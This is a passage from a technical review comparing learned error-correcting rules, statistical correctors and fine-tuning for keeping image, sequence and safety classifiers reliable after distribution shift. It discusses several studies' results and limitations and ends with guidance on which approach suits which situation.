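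The researchers tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery, with five vessel shapes as the classes. The classifier alone was right for about 42% of the 887 test images, an estimate based on its recall for each class. The corrector rejected 730 of its labels, and 108 of the remaining 157 (69%) were right. This made the accepted labels much more reliable, but the corrector also rejected roughly 70% of the classifier's correct labels. That might suit an archaeologist who checks the rejected pieces by hand, but it would be a poor result for a system that needs an answer for every piece.

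For two of the five classes, the corrector accepted more errors than the theory allowed. In the worse case, it accepted 11 of 15 errors, or 73%, against a stated maximum of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors, but if the true rate were exactly 46%, a result this bad would occur only about 3% of the time. They also used the same labelled images to design the scores and set the cut-offs, because labelled data were scarce. The theorem requires separate data for these steps, so its guarantee did not strictly apply.

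*Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same kind of corrector on a small network that reverses sequences and gets about 72% of them right. All 20 comparisons stayed within the guarantees. With the network's own confidence as the score, the corrector rejected 83% of errors, above the guaranteed 72%, but accepted only 56% of correct answers. It performed stably with as few as 25 labelled examples. The test involved no distribution shift between the labelled examples and the test data.

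In a second task, with brain scans, the classifier made only one error on the 232 labelled examples, and the guaranteed rate of rejecting errors fell to about 2.5%, which is practically useless. An accurate classifier is hard to certify this way because even a large labelled set contains few errors.

Engineers have to repeat the calibration whenever they change the corrector. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) compared two correctors for models that lose one of their inputs, such as the sound of a video. A cut-off calibrated for one did not transfer to the other. Once each had its own cut-off, their gains in accuracy differed by only 2.4 points at most.

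### What logical rules add

Logical rules can use evidence from outside the network. For example, a rule can use a map to test whether a GPS track follows a railway, while a corrector that reads only the base model's embedding can use that fact only if the network has represented it. Tyukin and colleagues' corrector also returns only "accept" or "reject", with no reason and no new label.

For hard constraints, logic adds a check on each answer. Chuprov and colleagues argue that neural methods without such a check still violate some constraints when the data shift, and that more computation at test time reduces these violations but doesn't eliminate them. This argument doesn't extend to most EDCR rules, which are only statistically reliable.

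Error detectors that don't use rules can also work after a shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained simple statistical error detectors on the internal states of six language models and then kept the detectors fixed. They still detected errors better than the models' own confidence did on all six models when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interfering information. With two of these changes at once, they were better on five of the six.

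EDCR could also offer the correctors' main advantage, a guarantee based on counting errors in fresh labelled samples. An engineer could count a finished rule's errors in labelled samples not used to learn it. No published EDCR study provides such a guarantee for a new environment. With one, a readable rule would usually be preferable to an equally accurate score that nobody can interpret.

### Using learned rules for retraining

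Rules learned from a model's errors can also help train a better model. Kricheli and colleagues used the constraints that Focused-EDR had recovered from images with coarse and fine labels in training, through Logic Tensor Networks (LTN). LTN turns a logical statement into a number that training can increase.

Suppose the network gives "tank" a probability of 0.9 and "2S19" a probability of 0.8. In one common version of the method, the statement "this is both a tank and a 2S19" has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The constraint that nothing is both has a truth value of 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. Training adjusts the weights to raise this value while also reducing ordinary labelling errors.

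| Images | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Clashing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 54.35% → 62.43% | 77.24% → 82.17% | 126 → 87 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 85.76% → 86.29% | 93.52% → 93.57% | 25 → 22 |
| OpenImage (36 classes) | 57.68% → 60.11% | 90.15% → 91.21% | 362 → 208 |

The gain on military vehicles is large, at 8 points of accuracy on the fine labels. On ImageNet, the gain is about 11 of 2,100 images for the fine labels and one image for the coarse labels, which could easily be chance.

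The military result suggests that leaving a network frozen has a real disadvantage. Retraining increased the number of correct fine labels by about 131, but only 126 of the original outputs contained a clash between the two labels, so a rule layer that repaired every clash would have corrected at most 126 fine labels. Retraining can change how the network processes an image, so it can also correct outputs that broke no constraint.

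It is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraints, because Kricheli and colleagues compared the retrained network with the original but not with one given the same extra training without constraints. They also drew the training and test images from the same collections, so the results do not show how the retrained network would perform in a new environment. They did not report the accuracy of a frozen network with correction rules on these images, which would have been the most direct comparison.

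An engineer who has the network's weights and enough computing time has little reason to use learned rules only as an outer layer, because the same rules can guide retraining and then check the retrained network's outputs. The engineer should fit the detection rules again after retraining, because the new network will make different mistakes.

### A fair test against fine-tuning

A fair comparison would train a rule learner and fine-tune the classifier on the same labelled samples from the new environment. No published study appears to have done this with symbolic rules. Xi and colleagues used labelled walks and drives in their few-shot tests, but did not report fine-tuning the base models on the same samples. The pottery study also lacks this comparison. Its corrector learned from 3,540 extra labelled images, including 542 of a shape for which the classifier had only 742 real training images.

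*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) is the closest work, though its corrector is not symbolic. It corrects safety classifiers, which label chatbot prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The corrector uses a classifier's internal state to identify and reverse verdicts that probably conflict with the written policy of the organisation using the classifier. It has separate statistical models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because mistaken "safe" verdicts look different from mistaken "unsafe" ones.

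The researchers simulated 100 shifts by adding harmful material of a kind the corrector had not seen. Refitting the corrector restored the required standard in 79 of them, using a median of 600 labels. They then chose one case in which refitting had failed and gave 480 new labels to both the corrector and a fine-tuning run. They repeated the fine-tuning run five times with different random settings.

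Fine-tuning alone raised recall for unsafe material by 6.3 points on average, but in four of the five runs it blocked too much harmless material. The fine-tuned classifier with a refitted corrector met the standard in all five. But the original classifier with a refitted corrector also met it when the test set was larger, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary. Fine-tuning caused negligible forgetting. On 1,290 separate items, each run changed between 4 and 8 correct verdicts to wrong ones and corrected between 3 and 8 wrong ones.

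This is one case, chosen because the corrector had struggled with it. The corrector relearned from its original labelled data as well as the 480 new items, so the two methods did not have exactly the same information. Still, the result suggests that a frozen classifier with a good corrector can compete with fine-tuning at this number of labels, and that the combination may be more dependable than fine-tuning alone.

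A test comparing symbolic rules with fine-tuning could use the GPS tracks with two classes removed, or the simulated drone pictures. Researchers could draw 25, 100 and 400 labelled samples at random, repeat each draw several times, and choose all settings using part of those samples. If the rule learner may train extra classifiers for its conditions, fine-tuning should get the same computing time. Researchers should measure accuracy on new and old data, and count rejected labels separately from wrong ones.

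The test should also include lighter forms of fine-tuning, because comparing rules only with full fine-tuning could make the rules look better than they are. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that fine-tuning only one block of layers beat fine-tuning the whole network across seven kinds of shift, although the best block depended on the shift. Full fine-tuning also tended to overwrite what the network had learned from its original data.

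With 25 samples, rules would have a good chance of outperforming fine-tuning, because the learner only has to choose among conditions people have already prepared. Fine-tuning should gain more from each additional label, since it can learn distinctions that no condition expresses. The number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes the rules would be the most useful result for someone choosing between them.

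### Which response suits which situation

If the weights are closed, the user can choose between rules and a corrector. Rules are better when someone can identify useful outside evidence, such as a map or a physical limit. A corrector is better when the provider returns confidence scores or embeddings and the user can label a few dozen outputs from the new environment. Sandoval and Topcu found that a corrector with access only to the classifier's score caught far fewer of the missed unsafe items than one that read the classifier's internal state, so asking the provider for more than a label is worthwhile.

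If the weights are open but no labels are available, test-time adaptation is worth trying for changes in appearance, such as weather or a new camera. It is a poor choice when new classes are likely. The operator should keep a copy of the original weights and a small set of labelled familiar inputs, and restore the original weights if accuracy on that set drops.

In an emergency, a hand-written rule is probably the quickest response. If a faulty sensor causes a classifier to label every parked car a pedestrian, an engineer can add a rule that blocks that output the same day and remove it after the repair. But rejecting outputs makes sense only if a person or another system can handle the rejected cases, because a driverless car has to keep steering even if it rejects half of its classifier's outputs.

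Fine-tuning or retraining is the better response to a lasting change if the weights and enough labels are available. When a city opens a tram line, tram journeys will appear in the classifier's data for decades, and it makes little sense to keep correcting a network that has no label for them. A rule layer can help in the meantime by flagging journeys that look misclassified. People can label some of these for the next round of training, along with a random sample of unflagged journeys, so that the new network also learns from errors the rules missed.
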